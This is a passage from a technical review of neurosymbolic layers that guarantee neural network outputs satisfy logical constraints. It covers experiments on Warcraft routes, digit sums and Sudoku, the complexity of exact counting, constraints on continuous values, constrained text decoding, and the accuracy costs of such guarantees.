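The bound is too loose to be useful here. If "animal" had 100 subclasses and came last, the width would be 100 and k^(w+1) would be 2¹⁰¹. But all 100 rules require the same value, "animal", so they never conflict and compilation adds no rules. The bound is more informative when rules require conflicting values, as in Sudoku.

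### Routes on Warcraft maps

Konathala and colleagues trained CASPER on 10,000 Warcraft maps and tested it on 1,000. A route is valid if it connects opposite corners, and optimal if it also has the lowest possible cost. All methods used the same image network, ResNet-18. DeepSoftLog and CTSketch are approximate methods that use the constraint only in training.

| Method | Optimal, 12×12 | Valid, 12×12 | Optimal, 30×30 | Valid, 30×30 |
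|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 59.7% | 62.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| CTSketch | 60.4% | 62.8% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| DeepSoftLog | 65.1% | 68.3% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| CCN+ | 74.2% | 100% | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER, training only | 57.8% | 60.5% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| CASPER, prediction only | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% | 100% |
| CASPER, both | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% | 100% |

Nearly all the benefit came from using the layer at prediction time. On the smaller maps, adding it to an already trained network raised the share of optimal routes by 18.6 percentage points. Training with the layer as well added only 0.4 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Without the distance penalty, training through the layer gave 77.5%, slightly worse than not training through it. A network trained with the layer but run without it did no better than the plain network.

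Zhao and colleagues warned that corrections added after training may give worse answers, but this mattered little here. In practice, CASPER worked as a repair, so an engineer with an existing network could get almost the full benefit without retraining.

On the larger maps, every route was valid, but only about one in eight was optimal and 40.5% were within 10% of optimal. The main weakness seems to be in what the network predicts from the map. In a further experiment, Konathala and colleagues trained a network to predict the cell at each step, and about 7% of its routes were optimal. An exact search over the same network's probabilities, restricted to moves down or right, reached only 6.3%. A better way of choosing the route is unlikely to help much if the probabilities don't distinguish the best route from similar ones.

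The comparison leaves out a strong competitor, in which a network predicts a traversal weight for each map square and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm uses these weights to find a route that is always valid. Konathala and colleagues excluded such methods because the algorithm, not the network, chooses the route. That is reasonable for a study of constraint layers, but someone who only needs valid routes on a large map could use one of these methods instead.

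### The time limit

The results for earlier exact layers depend on the encoding and on the time limit of five seconds per training example. For the semantic probabilistic layer's 12×12 results in 2022, Ahmed and colleagues used one yes-or-no variable for each of the grid's 264 edges. Konathala and colleagues used a variable for every possible move at every time step, a far larger problem, and their version timed out. The timeout therefore applies to one encoding and one implementation, and does not mean that the older layer cannot handle a 12×12 map.

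The published figures somewhat favour the older layer, which raised exact match from 55.0% to 78.2%, while CASPER raised it from 58.5% to 73.9%. The two experiments differ in their encodings and training, so this doesn't establish which layer is more accurate. There is no published head-to-head result at this size because one of the layers never finished. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) used a soft method, a training penalty that approximates semantic loss. It raised exact match on Warcraft maps from 44.8% to 61.2%, but more than a quarter of the routes were still invalid.

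### Walks that go round in circles

On these maps, CASPER directly guarantees a walk rather than a path, because the route can return to a cell it has already visited. The encoding has one variable for each time step, whose value is the cell the route occupies. It requires each cell to be next to the previous one, and the route to stay at the destination once it arrives.

This choice keeps compilation manageable because each step shares a rule only with the steps just before and after it, so the conflict width is 1 on a map of any size. A rule against revisiting cells would link every pair of steps. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* shows that cycles in a graph are crucial to whether exact reasoning about simple paths is tractable. Numbering the steps removes the cycles, since each move leads to a later step, but it lets the route visit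 the same cell at more than one step.

A separate procedure then deletes the loops before scoring. Removing a loop from a valid walk leaves a connected route with the same start and end, so the final route is guaranteed to be valid. This guarantee depends on both the layer and the loop removal.

The loops are common because the main experiment used the same cell probabilities at every time step, so the network gave no indication of when the route should reach each cell. Konathala and colleagues found that the walk moved back and forth along the predicted route and reached the destination only when the deadline forced it to. Scoring after loop removal does not count this back-and-forth movement.

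They also trained a network to predict a separate distribution for each step. At least 97% of its walks on 12×12 maps then had no loops, but even the best version produced optimal routes only 69.5% of the time, compared with 78.7% in the main experiment.

The encoding also took some manual work. For each time step, Konathala and colleagues removed cells that the route could not yet have reached, or from which it could no longer reach the destination in time. On 30×30 maps, this cut compilation from 32.1 hours to about 16 minutes. The CASPER layer itself needs no problem-specific engineering beyond the statement of the constraint, as they say, but stating the constraint well took quite a lot of engineering here.

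### Adding up a thousand digits

The next experiment tested scalability. The network received images of handwritten digits and had to predict each digit and their sum, with the constraint that the predicted sum equal the sum of the predicted digits.

| Number of digits | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 95.9% | 84.5% | 52.9% | 11.8% | 2.4% |
| CTSketch | 95.0% | 82.4% | 51.7% | 8.4% | 2.3% |

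The figures are the share of sums that were right. CASPER was the only exact layer to get beyond two digits within the time limit. At 1,024 digits it took 240 seconds per pass through the training data, about the same as CTSketch, but it got more than 97% of the sums wrong. The constraint only requires the sum to match the predicted digits, so one misread digit usually makes the sum wrong.

This constraint is also easy to satisfy without a special layer, because a program can add up the predicted digits. CTSketch and three of the other methods did this, so their answers were consistent by construction too. CASPER's network instead had a separate output for the sum. With 16 digits and no constraint layer, that output matched the digits only 4.3% of the time. Applying CASPER at prediction time raised the accuracy of the sum to 84.0%. Adding up the predicted digits would give about the same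 accuracy, since the chance of reading all 16 correctly at 98.9% each is 84%.

The experiment partly supports the shortcut for the projection. With 256 digits, the shortcut took 62 seconds per pass, while a version that used a general-purpose optimisation program took 815. But that program ran on an ordinary processor, and Konathala and colleagues do not report times for the exact method based on sorting, which would be a closer competitor.

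### Sudoku, one group at a time

In the last experiment, one network read the handwritten clues of a 9×9 Sudoku and another filled in the board. CASPER then adjusted the completed board. Next, a third network erased the cells it classified as unreliable, and a conventional logic program refilled them.

| Method | Boards right before the logic program | Boards right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A-NeSI | 18.9% | 70.0% |
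| CTSketch | 25.2% | 81.0% |
| CASPER | 66.0% | 84.7% |

A-NeSI is another approximate method. CASPER greatly improved accuracy on the intermediate boards but improved it much less on the final boards, because the logic program could correct many of the other methods' mistakes. The results were similar when a fine-tuned language model, Qwen2.5-14B, filled in the board. In that test, CASPER got 65.3% of the intermediate boards and 81.8% of the final boards right.

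The guarantee is weaker for Sudoku than for the Warcraft maps. Each cell shares a row, column or 3×3 box with 20 others, so the conflict width is high and compiling the rules for the whole board is intractable. Konathala and colleagues instead applied the rule against repeated digits separately to each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

The theorem covers a set of rules that the layer compiles and enforces together, so it applies to each group of nine cells separately but not to the whole board. A correction that removes a repeated 5 from a row might replace it with a 7 when the column already contains a 7. The appendices contain no proof that the 27 corrections produce a valid board, and no figure for how many boards were valid.

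The layer did not always produce a valid solution to the puzzle. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so any complete board that keeps the clues and obeys the rules must be right. The 34% of boards that were wrong after CASPER must therefore have broken a rule or contained a wrong clue.

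## Which constraints on labels, numbers and text can be guaranteed

Sudoku has simple rules, but CASPER could guarantee them only within one row, column or box at a time. In general, a layer can guarantee a constraint if three conditions hold:

- The constraint mentions only quantities that the system outputs or reads exactly.
- Every input leaves at least one allowed output.
- The layer can find an allowed output in the time available.

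For the whole Sudoku board, the obstacle is time. Other rules fail for reasons that no faster computer would fix.

### Facts the system cannot see

Suppose a system that recommends medicines must never recommend penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. If the system reads the patient's record, a layer can enforce the rule "if the record lists a penicillin allergy, do not recommend penicillin", but this guarantee covers only allergies listed in the record. If records omit the allergy for two in every hundred allergic patients, the rule does not protect those two. Similarly, if another network infers allergies from a doctor's notes, the rule does not protect patients whose allergies that network misses.

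The only way to cover unrecorded allergies is to enforce a stricter rule that does not mention them. A layer can easily guarantee "Never recommend penicillin", which protects every allergic patient but also denies penicillin to everyone else. "Recommend penicillin only if the record contains a negative allergy test" denies it to fewer people but relies on the test being right.

### Rules that span several predictions

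Suppose the system makes one recommendation in the morning and another in the evening for a patient who must never combine drugs A and C. A layer that checks each recommendation separately could allow A in the morning and C in the evening. Similarly, the judge models described earlier produced contradictions mostly when they gave their verdicts in separate calls.

The layer needs a memory to store the morning's recommendation, so that it can read it exactly as an input in the evening. But the stored recommendation can leave the layer with no allowed output. Suppose an infection requires drug A or drug B, and neither is safe with C. If the patient took C in the morning and has an infection by the evening, every possible recommendation breaks a rule. CCN+ and CASPER avoid such conflicts by deriving extra rules in advance, but all their variables are known from the start. Here, the layer would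 have to withhold C from anyone who might later develop an infection.

Some rules compare a prediction with what the network would predict for other inputs. For example, an engineer may want a photograph labeled "cat" to keep that label if a few pixels change. A layer that receives only the final scores for the original photograph cannot check this, because it lacks the scores for the altered versions. Formal verification is the appropriate method for such rules.

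### Rules that contradict each other

*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) describes a layer whose rules depend on the input. In one experiment, a network classified blood cells by their gene activity. A typical rule was that if certain genes are active enough, at least one of a given set of cell types must have a high probability. Suppose one rule requires a probability of at least 0.6 for "B cell" and another requires the same for "T cell". If a noisy measurement triggers both rules, no output can satisfy them, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

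In such cases, DisjunctiveNet returns the network's original output unchanged, so its guarantee covers only inputs whose rules are compatible. An engineer could instead let the system answer "no prediction" and write the rules so that they always allow this answer. The system would then always have an allowed output, but that output might not be useful.

### Why counting is harder than choosing

For constraints on labels, the time a layer needs depends on whether it must find just one allowed combination of labels, as a repair does, or compute the total probability of all allowed combinations (the weighted model count), as the semantic probabilistic layer does.

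The weighted model count is hard to compute because any program that computes it can also count the solutions of a formula. If each of n labels has a probability of 0.5, every combination has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the weighted model count by 2ⁿ gives the number of allowed combinations. For the photograph, this is 5/8 × 8 = 5.

#P ("sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where any proposed solution is easy to check. The better-known class NP involves only deciding whether at least one solution exists. Counting the solutions of a formula is #P-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in #P. It would also give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, since a count above zero means that a solution exists.

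Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) explain in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that even approximating the count with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard. They also prove that computing the gradients for training is as hard as counting.

Choosing the most probable allowed combination can be easier because it doesn't need the total. Before the semantic probabilistic layer divides by the total, 0.604, "cat, animal" has a probability of 0.189 and the empty combination has 0.154. Dividing both by the total doesn't change which is larger. The layer still needs the total to report probabilities and to train.

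A layer can therefore also approximate the total without losing its guarantee, as long as it still checks the constraint exactly. The reported probabilities would be slightly wrong, but forbidden combinations would still have zero probability. Valentin and colleagues offer such an approximation with a bound on its error.

Their exact method saves time by checking, partway through a combination, whether the remaining values can still affect the outcome. Suppose a network reads two four-digit numbers whose sum must be 3,916. The eight digits have 100 million possible combinations, but if the last digits are 0 and 4, the sum cannot end in 6, so the program can skip a million combinations at once. Such checks do not change the worst case, but *DPNL*, a later paper on the method, reports that they substantially extend the range of problems exact reasoning can handle.

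### Labels that share few rules

Counting is manageable when the rules connect the labels loosely. For example, if 1,000 labels form a chain in which each label implies the next, a program can go through them in order and compute two totals for each label: the probability of all allowed combinations so far in which that label is true, and the probability of those in which it is false. This takes about 2,000 totals instead of a table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows.

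Treewidth measures roughly how many labels the program must track at once. It is the smallest conflict width across all orders of the labels. The chain and the constraint on the photograph both have a treewidth of 1. According to *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (2024), the time needed for both counting and choosing grows linearly with the number of labels but exponentially with the treewidth.

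The exponential part soon dominates. If each square of a grid has a label and each rule links two neighbouring squares, the treewidth equals the length of a side. A 12×12 grid needs on the order of 144 × 2¹² steps, or about 590,000, and a 30×30 grid needs on the order of 900 × 2³⁰, or nearly a trillion.

Low treewidth is sufficient for fast counting but not necessary. The rule that exactly one of n labels is true connects every label to every other, so its treewidth is n − 1. Yet its circuit is small, because checking the labels in order requires tracking only whether a true one has already appeared. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* points out that most constraints in neurosymbolic research have no fixed limit on their treewidth, and examines several families separately.

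### What each family of constraints allows

The table combines results from that paper with the layers described earlier. Its entries hold for networks that give each label an independent probability. "Fast" means the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. "Hard" means no known algorithm is fast for every constraint in the family.

| Constraint | Most probable allowed output | Exact probabilities | Guarantee available |
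|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one parent per class | fast | fast | consistent output and a full distribution |
| Hierarchy, several parents per class | fast | hard | consistent output, for example from the max-based layer |
| Exactly k of n labels | fast | fast | consistent output and a full distribution |
| Hierarchy with any exclusions | hard | hard | consistent output, setting one label at a time |
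| Stratified rules | hard | hard | consistent output, in time proportional to the number of rules |
| Rankings | fast | hard | the most probable ranking |
| Paths in a graph without cycles | fast | fast | consistent output and a full distribution |
| Paths in a graph with cycles | hard | hard | a valid path, not always the most probable |
| Any formula | hard | hard | consistent output, if the solver or compiler finishes |

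Counting the label combinations that a class hierarchy allows is fast if each class has only one parent, but #P-hard once classes can have several, as when a guide dog is both a dog and a working animal. Finding the allowed set of labels with the highest total log-odds, as in repairs, is still fast for hierarchies of any shape, because a standard minimum-cut algorithm solves it.

Exclusions, such as "not red light, or not green light", also make it NP-hard to find the most probable allowed output, because that task includes the problem of picking the largest set of mutually compatible labels. Finding just any allowed output is trivial, since a combination with no labels satisfies every hierarchy and every exclusion.

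A layer that sets one label at a time avoids this problem because it does not search for the most probable combination. Its compile phase also takes little computation here, because combining two rules that each contain two labels never produces a rule with more than two, and the 41 labels in the driving data allow only about 3,300 such rules.

The problem is easier in the common case where the hierarchy is a tree and two classes exclude each other unless one is above the other. The only allowed outputs are then a class together with everything above it, or no labels at all. A hierarchy of 1,000 classes has 1,001 allowed outputs, few enough for a program to list.

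Stratified rules can express any set of requirements of the form "a or b", for example as "not a implies b". Finding the most probable output may then require finding the smallest set of labels that satisfies them all, which is another NP-hard problem. CCN is fast because it adds labels in a fixed order and does not compare all the alternatives.

A ranking pairs each item with a position. Matching algorithms can quickly find the most probable ranking, but adding up the probabilities of all rankings is #P-hard. The sushi task had only 24 possible rankings, but 20 items can be ranked in about 2.4 quintillion ways. Circuits also handle such problems poorly. For the related task of pairing neighbouring points on a grid, *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* proves that even circuits that only have to find the most probable answer must be exponentially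 large, although a matching algorithm finds it quickly. A repair based on matching can therefore handle problems that are too large for a semantic probabilistic layer.

The most probable path is harder to find than a short route in navigation software, which assumes that no step has a negative weight. When each edge has its own probability, adding an edge with a probability above 0.5 makes the combination more probable, so that edge has a negative weight. The best path may therefore take long detours to include such edges. In the extreme case, the problem becomes finding a path that visits every point, which is NP-hard. Predicting a weight for each map square, as in the alternative to CASPER mentioned earlier, avoids this difficulty if the weights are never negative.

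These results describe whole families of constraints, and a particular constraint may be easier to guarantee than its family as a whole. The difficulty also depends on how the constraint is encoded. Researchers once treated adding many handwritten digits as a task to which exact methods could not scale, but others later found an encoding that makes the computation time grow only linearly with the number of digits.

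### Training when the exact count is out of reach

A guarantee depends on the final output step, so an engineer can still train the network with approximate gradients. Maene and colleagues tested how closely various approximations match the direction of the true gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one.

On the driving rules, the fuzzy penalty that uses products scored 0.918. A method that drew 10,000 random label combinations scored 0.006, as expected, because only about one in 440,000 combinations satisfies those rules and the method learns nothing until it finds one. On harder formulas from a counting competition, the fuzzy penalty scored between 0.54 and 0.64. In a separate test on 33 of the easier competition formulas, none of the fast approximations could reliably make the formula likely to hold, although exact methods could handle all 33.

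Random sampling improves as the network becomes more confident. When a network learned to add four-digit numbers, the sampled gradients were useless at first but became accurate after about 700 training steps. But Maene and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the network must already be right about nearly all the labels before sampling becomes efficient.

### Numbers with forbidden gaps

Many systems output numbers instead of labels. A typical constraint on these numbers combines linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "y ≤ 3 or y ≥ 7" forbids everything between 3 and 7. Such gaps are awkward because two allowed values, such as 3 and 7, can have a forbidden average, in this case 5.

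*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin et al., 2025) extends the semantic probabilistic layer to continuous numbers. Its probabilistic algebraic layer assigns zero probability to values that violate the constraint, then divides the remaining probabilities by their total. Because the values are continuous, this total is an integral instead of a sum.

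The layer builds the distribution from polynomials so that it can compute the total over the allowed values quickly. Suppose y lies between 0 and 10, and the network represents its distribution as a + b × y. Integrating over the two allowed intervals, 0 to 3 and 7 to 10, gives a total of 6a + 30b. The layer computes the 6 and the 30 once, before training. For each input, the network supplies a and b, and finding the total takes a few operations. The actual layer uses more flexible curves that cannot become negative.

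They tested the layer on overhead videos of a university campus, after marking the areas where nobody could go. A network received five points on the path of a pedestrian or vehicle and predicted other positions on that path. The layer gave the forbidden areas a probability of zero. An ordinary network that predicted a mixture of bell curves gave them a probability of 14 to 21% on average, and DeepSeaProbLog, an earlier neurosymbolic system, gave them 36 to 49%. The new layer also fitted the true positions better than either.

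The guarantee covers each predicted position separately, so the straight line between two allowed positions can still go through a building. The map is also fixed, so the layer does not account for an obstacle that appeared later. If someone adds the obstacle to the map, the layer can calculate the probability of hitting it. The prediction had only two outputs, the coordinates of a point. Exact integration is #P-hard in general and becomes much slower as the number of outputs grows.

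The disjunctive refinement layer, which Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, introduced for generating artificial data tables, does not compute a distribution. It corrects one number at a time, in a chosen order, by moving it to the nearest allowed value. Suppose y must satisfy these rules:

- y is at least a and at most d
- if y is greater than b, it is at least c

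With a = 2, b = 4, c = 7 and d = 10, y can be between 2 and 4 or between 7 and 10. The layer changes a prediction of 5 to 4 and a prediction of 6 to 7.

But if a = 5, b = 4, c = 12 and d = 10, no value of y works. y must be at least 5, which is greater than b, so it must also be at least 12, which is greater than d. Like CCN+, the layer prevents this by deriving extra rules before training. In this example, the extra rules are "a ≤ d" and "a ≤ b, or c ≤ d". The layer enforces them on the earlier numbers, so y always has an allowed value. The number of extra rules can grow very quickly.

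Stoian and Giunchiglia added the layer to five generative models. In 13 of 25 test scenarios, more than half of the rows generated without the layer broke a rule, and in five of those scenarios every row did. The layer removed all the violations. It also improved the F1 score of other models trained on the data by up to 21.4%.

Correcting numbers one at a time can change them more than necessary. Suppose y must be at least 10 times x, and the network predicts x = 1 and y = 0. If x comes first, the layer leaves it at 1 and raises y to 10. Lowering x to 0 would have changed the output by only 1. DisjunctiveNet corrects all the numbers together by finding the allowed output with the smallest total change.

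It does so with linear programming, a fast method for optimising under linear inequalities. Linear programming cannot handle gaps in the allowed values, and filling the gap between 3 and 7 would allow a forbidden value such as 4.5. Pal and Li therefore add the distance from the original prediction as an extra coordinate before they fill the gap. If the network predicts 4.5, the nearest points of the two allowed pieces are 3, at a distance of 1.5, and 7, at a distance of 2.5. Filling the gap adds the points on the line between these two, which all have a distance above 1.5, so the program returns 3, the point with the smallest distance.

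The proof requires a solver that returns a corner of the region it searches. If the network predicts exactly 5, both 3 and 7 are at a distance of 2, and so is every point on the line between them. A solver that stops in the middle of that line could return 5, which the rule forbids.

In a simulated cooling system, DisjunctiveNet set a fan, a chiller and a pump according to seven rules, such as "in hot weather, run the chiller at 0.45 or more, or the fan at 0.75 or more". It satisfied every rule, even in conditions hotter and more humid than those in training. Each prediction took about 29 milliseconds. The amount of computation can double with each additional rule that offers two options. In an artificial test with ten such rules, a prediction took 0.92 seconds. A faster version that fills the gaps for each rule separately took 8 milliseconds, but it does not guarantee consistency.

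According to the main text, the full method satisfied all compatible rules on blood cells, but the detailed results give rates of only 88 to 95%. An exact method should reach 100%, so either the implementation or the measurement did not match the theorem.

### Why text is harder than labels

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates the probability of each possible next token from all the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

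Even simple constraints are hard to evaluate for a language model. With an independent output layer, the network directly outputs the probability that the last label is "cat". With a language model, the probability that the twentieth token is "cat" depends on the previous nineteen tokens and can differ for every possible beginning. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁸⁹ beginnings of that length. A circuit saves work by reusing partial sums across many combinations, but here each beginning needs its own. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, who introduced pseudo-semantic loss in 2023, note that computing a constraint's probability is #P-hard even when the constraint is simple.

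It is much easier to make sure that a text is valid. Before the model generates each token, a program can set the probability of every rule-breaking token to zero, which is called masking. To do this, the program has to check whether a partial text can still be completed into a valid one. For many rules, it can use a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads the text. To require the word "cat", for example, the automaton needs to record whether the word has appeared and how much of it the latest characters match.

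Masking can guarantee that the output is valid JSON, contains a keyword, or avoids banned words. A length limit can break the guarantee, because JSON that stops halfway is invalid, so the program must also check that enough tokens remain to finish.

### Valid text with the wrong probabilities

Masking guarantees valid text but distorts the model's probabilities. Suppose a model writes two words. The first is "small" with probability 0.8 and "large" with probability 0.2. After "small", the model writes "cat" with probability 0.99 and "animal" with probability 0.01. After "large", it writes "cat" with probability 0.1 and "animal" with probability 0.9. The second word must be "animal".

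| Text | Original probability | Correct share among allowed texts | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| small animal | 0.008 | 4% | 80% |
| large animal | 0.18 | 96% | 20% |

Masking does not affect the first word, because "animal" can follow either choice. It then forces the second word to be "animal", even after "small", where the model gives "animal" a very low probability. The resulting text is valid but unlikely under the model.

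The correct method would multiply the probability of each first word by the chance that the rest of the text will satisfy the constraint. This gives 0.8 × 0.01 for "small" and 0.2 × 0.9 for "large". But computing that chance is intractable for long texts, so practical methods estimate it.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this distortion and estimates it by repeated sampling. The algorithm starts by assuming that every permitted beginning will lead to an allowed text. After it writes "small animal" once, it lowers the weight of "small" from 0.8 to 0.008, because only 1% of the probability after "small" leads to an allowed text. Every output obeys the grammar, and the probabilities approach the correct ones with more samples, though long texts can require a great many.

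Ctrl-G, which Zhang, Kung and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a hidden Markov model to look ahead. This second model is simpler than the language model and summarises the text so far as one of a fixed number of states. Ctrl-G combines those states with the states of an automaton to calculate the chance of satisfying the constraint, which is exact only for the simpler model. It then multiplies this chance by the language model's probability for each next token.

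Suppose the simpler model estimates the chances of "animal" as 0.05 after "small" and 0.8 after "large". The weights are then 0.04 and 0.16, so Ctrl-G writes "small animal" 20% of the time. This is above the correct 4%, but much closer to it than the 80% from masking. Errors in the simpler model can affect which valid text Ctrl-G writes, but the text is still guaranteed to be valid because the automaton rules out every beginning that cannot lead to valid text.

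### Working near a sample

Pseudo-semantic loss is a soft constraint method. It starts from a text the model has written and considers changing one token at a time while keeping the others fixed, which gives separate token probabilities for each position. It then treats the positions as independent so that a circuit can compute an approximate semantic loss.

If the sample is "small cat", the probability of changing "cat" to "animal" is 0.01, so the approximate loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The true probability of satisfying the constraint is 0.188, which would give a loss of 1.7. The approximation covers only texts close to the sample. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck used it to train a model to avoid a list of toxic words, but the trained model can still write them.

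A 2025 method called locally constrained resampling uses the same approximation but guarantees that the output satisfies the constraint. It again starts from a sample and calculates separate probabilities for each position. It then removes the forbidden combinations instead of training on the result, draws several allowed texts, and chooses among them using weights that correct for the approximation.

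Starting from "small cat", the approximation proposes "small animal" about 98% of the time and "large animal" about 2%. But "large animal" is more than 20 times as likely under the language model, so the correction strongly favours it if it is among the drawn texts, which it may not be when there are few draws. Every output still satisfies the constraint, and only the probabilities are approximate. On Sudoku puzzles, where the constraint alone determines the answer, the method solved every board, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, leading models of 2024, solved fewer than half.

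### Words and what they mean

All these guarantees apply to the characters in a text. A program can check whether a reply contains a banned word, but a rule such as "do not insult the reader" is about meaning, and a model can write an insult using only permitted words. An engineer could train a classifier to detect insults and block every reply it flags. This would guarantee only that the classifier did not flag the replies that get through, just as the penicillin rule can guarantee only that the record lists no allergy.

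A guarantee can cover only part of an answer. Suppose a language model labels the blurred photograph by filling in a form with yes or no for "cat", "dog" and "animal", and then writes a comment. An automaton can restrict the form to the five allowed combinations, so the model can never answer yes for "cat" and no for "animal" on the form. But it could still write in the comment that the picture shows a cat and no animal.

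## What a guarantee costs in accuracy

Making every output satisfy the constraint has four possible costs:

- Exact match: fewer outputs are right in every label.
- Hamming score: fewer individual labels are right.
- Computing time: training or prediction takes longer.
- Wrong constraints: the layer rules out an answer that is in fact correct.

### Exact match

If every correct answer satisfies the constraint, adding a guarantee to a finished network need not lower exact match at all.

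The semantic probabilistic layer divides by a total Z that is never more than 1, so the probability of the correct answer stays the same or rises. The probabilities of the other allowed combinations change by the same factor, so none can overtake that of the correct answer.

Repair cannot lower exact match, for a similar reason. An output with every label right is allowed, so repair leaves it unchanged. A forbidden output already has at least one wrong label, so replacing it cannot lose an exact match. *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* proves this for replacement by the most probable allowed output, but the same argument holds for any allowed replacement. It also follows that repair can raise exact match by at most the share of outputs that were forbidden.

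CCN+ also leaves outputs that already satisfy the rules unchanged if an engineer adds it after training, because it moves a label across the threshold only when a rule requires it.

These arguments compare the same network with and without the correction, so they don't cover a network trained with the layer in place, whose weights will be different. They also don't cover penalties such as semantic loss. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) proves that a penalty can increase the lowest error that training can reach, even if the constraint is true, because training sacrifices some accuracy to reduce violations. But the penalty also excludes networks that often break the constraint, which narrows the gap between errors on the training data and errors on new data.

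### Hamming score

Suppose a photograph shows exactly two of a cat, a dog and a horse, but is so blurred that each pair is equally likely. Each animal is present with probability 2/3, so an output layer that treats the animals as independent predicts all three, even if its probabilities are correct.

| Output | Labels right, on average | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, horse | 2 of 3 | never |
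| cat, dog | 1.67 of 3 | one time in three |

The forbidden output always gets two labels right. The allowed output gets all three right if the animals are a cat and a dog, but one right for either of the other pairs, for an average of (3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.67. The guarantee lowers the Hamming score from 67% to 56% and raises exact match from zero to 33%. A better network could not avoid this trade-off, because the probabilities are already correct.

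*A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) states that capturing the dependence between labels is crucial for exact match but, in theory, unnecessary for the Hamming score. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, derive limits on the exact-match error of networks trained for either measure. The limit grows at most in proportion to the number of labels with Hamming training, and in proportion to its square root with exact-match training. These limits are close when there are few labels, and the conflict between the two measures is then often mild.

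If a network's probabilities are right, rules about two labels never force this choice. When "a or b" always holds, their probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and thresholding at 0.5 satisfies the rule. Every rule in a class hierarchy involves two labels, yet the semantic probabilistic layer had a slightly lower Hamming score than the max-based layer on 11 of 12 hierarchies.

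One likely reason is that the layer returns the most probable combination, which is the best choice only for exact match. Suppose its probabilities for the blurred photograph of a cat are correct. Its output, "cat, animal", is entirely right 31% of the time and gets 1.97 labels right on average. "Animal" alone is entirely right 21% of the time but gets 2.07 labels right on average. The constraint allows both outputs, so an engineer who cares more about individual labels could choose "animal" and keep the guarantee.

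### When the constraint is wrong

Suppose an engineer adds the rule "not cat, or not dog" because no training photograph shows both animals. If a new photograph shows both, the layer gives the correct answer zero probability, however clear the picture is. If 3% of photographs show both, exact-match accuracy cannot exceed 97%. Retraining does not help, because the layer enforces the rule whatever the network's weights are.

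A gentler correction would lower the probability of forbidden combinations without reducing it to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that such a correction can reduce a model's error if and only if the model violates the constraint more than the correct answers do. If 3% of photographs show both a cat and a dog, some reduction helps a network that gives "cat and dog" an average probability of 10%, but any reduction harms one that gives it 2%.

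*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* tested wrong constraints by putting formulas written by language models into semantic probabilistic layers. On one visual reasoning task, a formula allowed only 2% of the valid combinations, and F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.70. But formulas equivalent to the correct one also lowered F1 on this task by 0.04 and 0.05, so the mistake explains only part of the drop.

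Formulas that allow too many combinations seem to do less harm. On the Warcraft maps, two language models wrote formulas that allowed 1.75 times as many combinations as they should have, and F1 fell by only 0.01 and 0.03. The network can learn from the labels to avoid the extra combinations, but this isn't guaranteed. An engineer who doubts a rule may therefore be better off leaving it out. This gives up the guarantee for that rule but keeps every correct answer possible.

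Soft rules also tolerate mistakes better. In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), randomly deleting more and more of the soft rules made the model gradually worse at recognizing concepts. With the rules intact, the main version got 76.8% of driving decisions right, and a variant with hard rules got 76.7%.

### A test with random constraints

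A real dataset usually comes with one fixed constraint, so it cannot show what happens as the constraint gets tighter. Buleshnyi and colleagues built NeSySy, a program that generates artificial tasks, to study this. For yes-or-no labels, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random combination of 15 labels.
2. Draw random clauses of three labels each, some of them negated, and discard any clause that the chosen combination breaks. At least one combination then satisfies the whole constraint.
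3. Train a "generator" network that turns ten numbers between 0 and 1 into 15 labels. Its loss rewards outputs that are varied and close to allowed combinations.
4. Give this network random inputs and change each forbidden output to the nearest allowed one. The results are the correct answers for the task.

The clause-to-variable ratio controls how tight the constraint is. At a ratio of 2, the 15 labels have 30 clauses, each of which rules out an eighth of all combinations.

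Buleshnyi and colleagues compared a plain network with three alternatives. The first adds CCN+ as the last layer and trains the network with it. The second trains the plain network as usual, then uses a solver to correct outputs that violate the constraint, with as few changes as possible. The third is a sequential model, in which a second network is not given the constraint and predicts the labels in order from the plain network's probabilities and the labels already chosen.

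Each main task had 5,000 examples, 70% of them for training. In general, each setting had 25 runs, five on each of five datasets. For the main comparison, however, the appendix lists three network sizes with three random starting points each, and the results are for each method's best size. The table shows the change in exact match from the plain network, in percentage points, with standard errors.

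| Ratio | CCN+ | Solver repair | Sequential model | Violations, plain network | Violations, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.02 ± 0.77 | +3.86 ± 0.53 | +7.48 ± 0.77 | 10.46% | 1.12% |
| 3 | +0.02 ± 1.07 | +2.90 ± 0.56 | +6.16 ± 1.40 | 8.68% | 0.44% |
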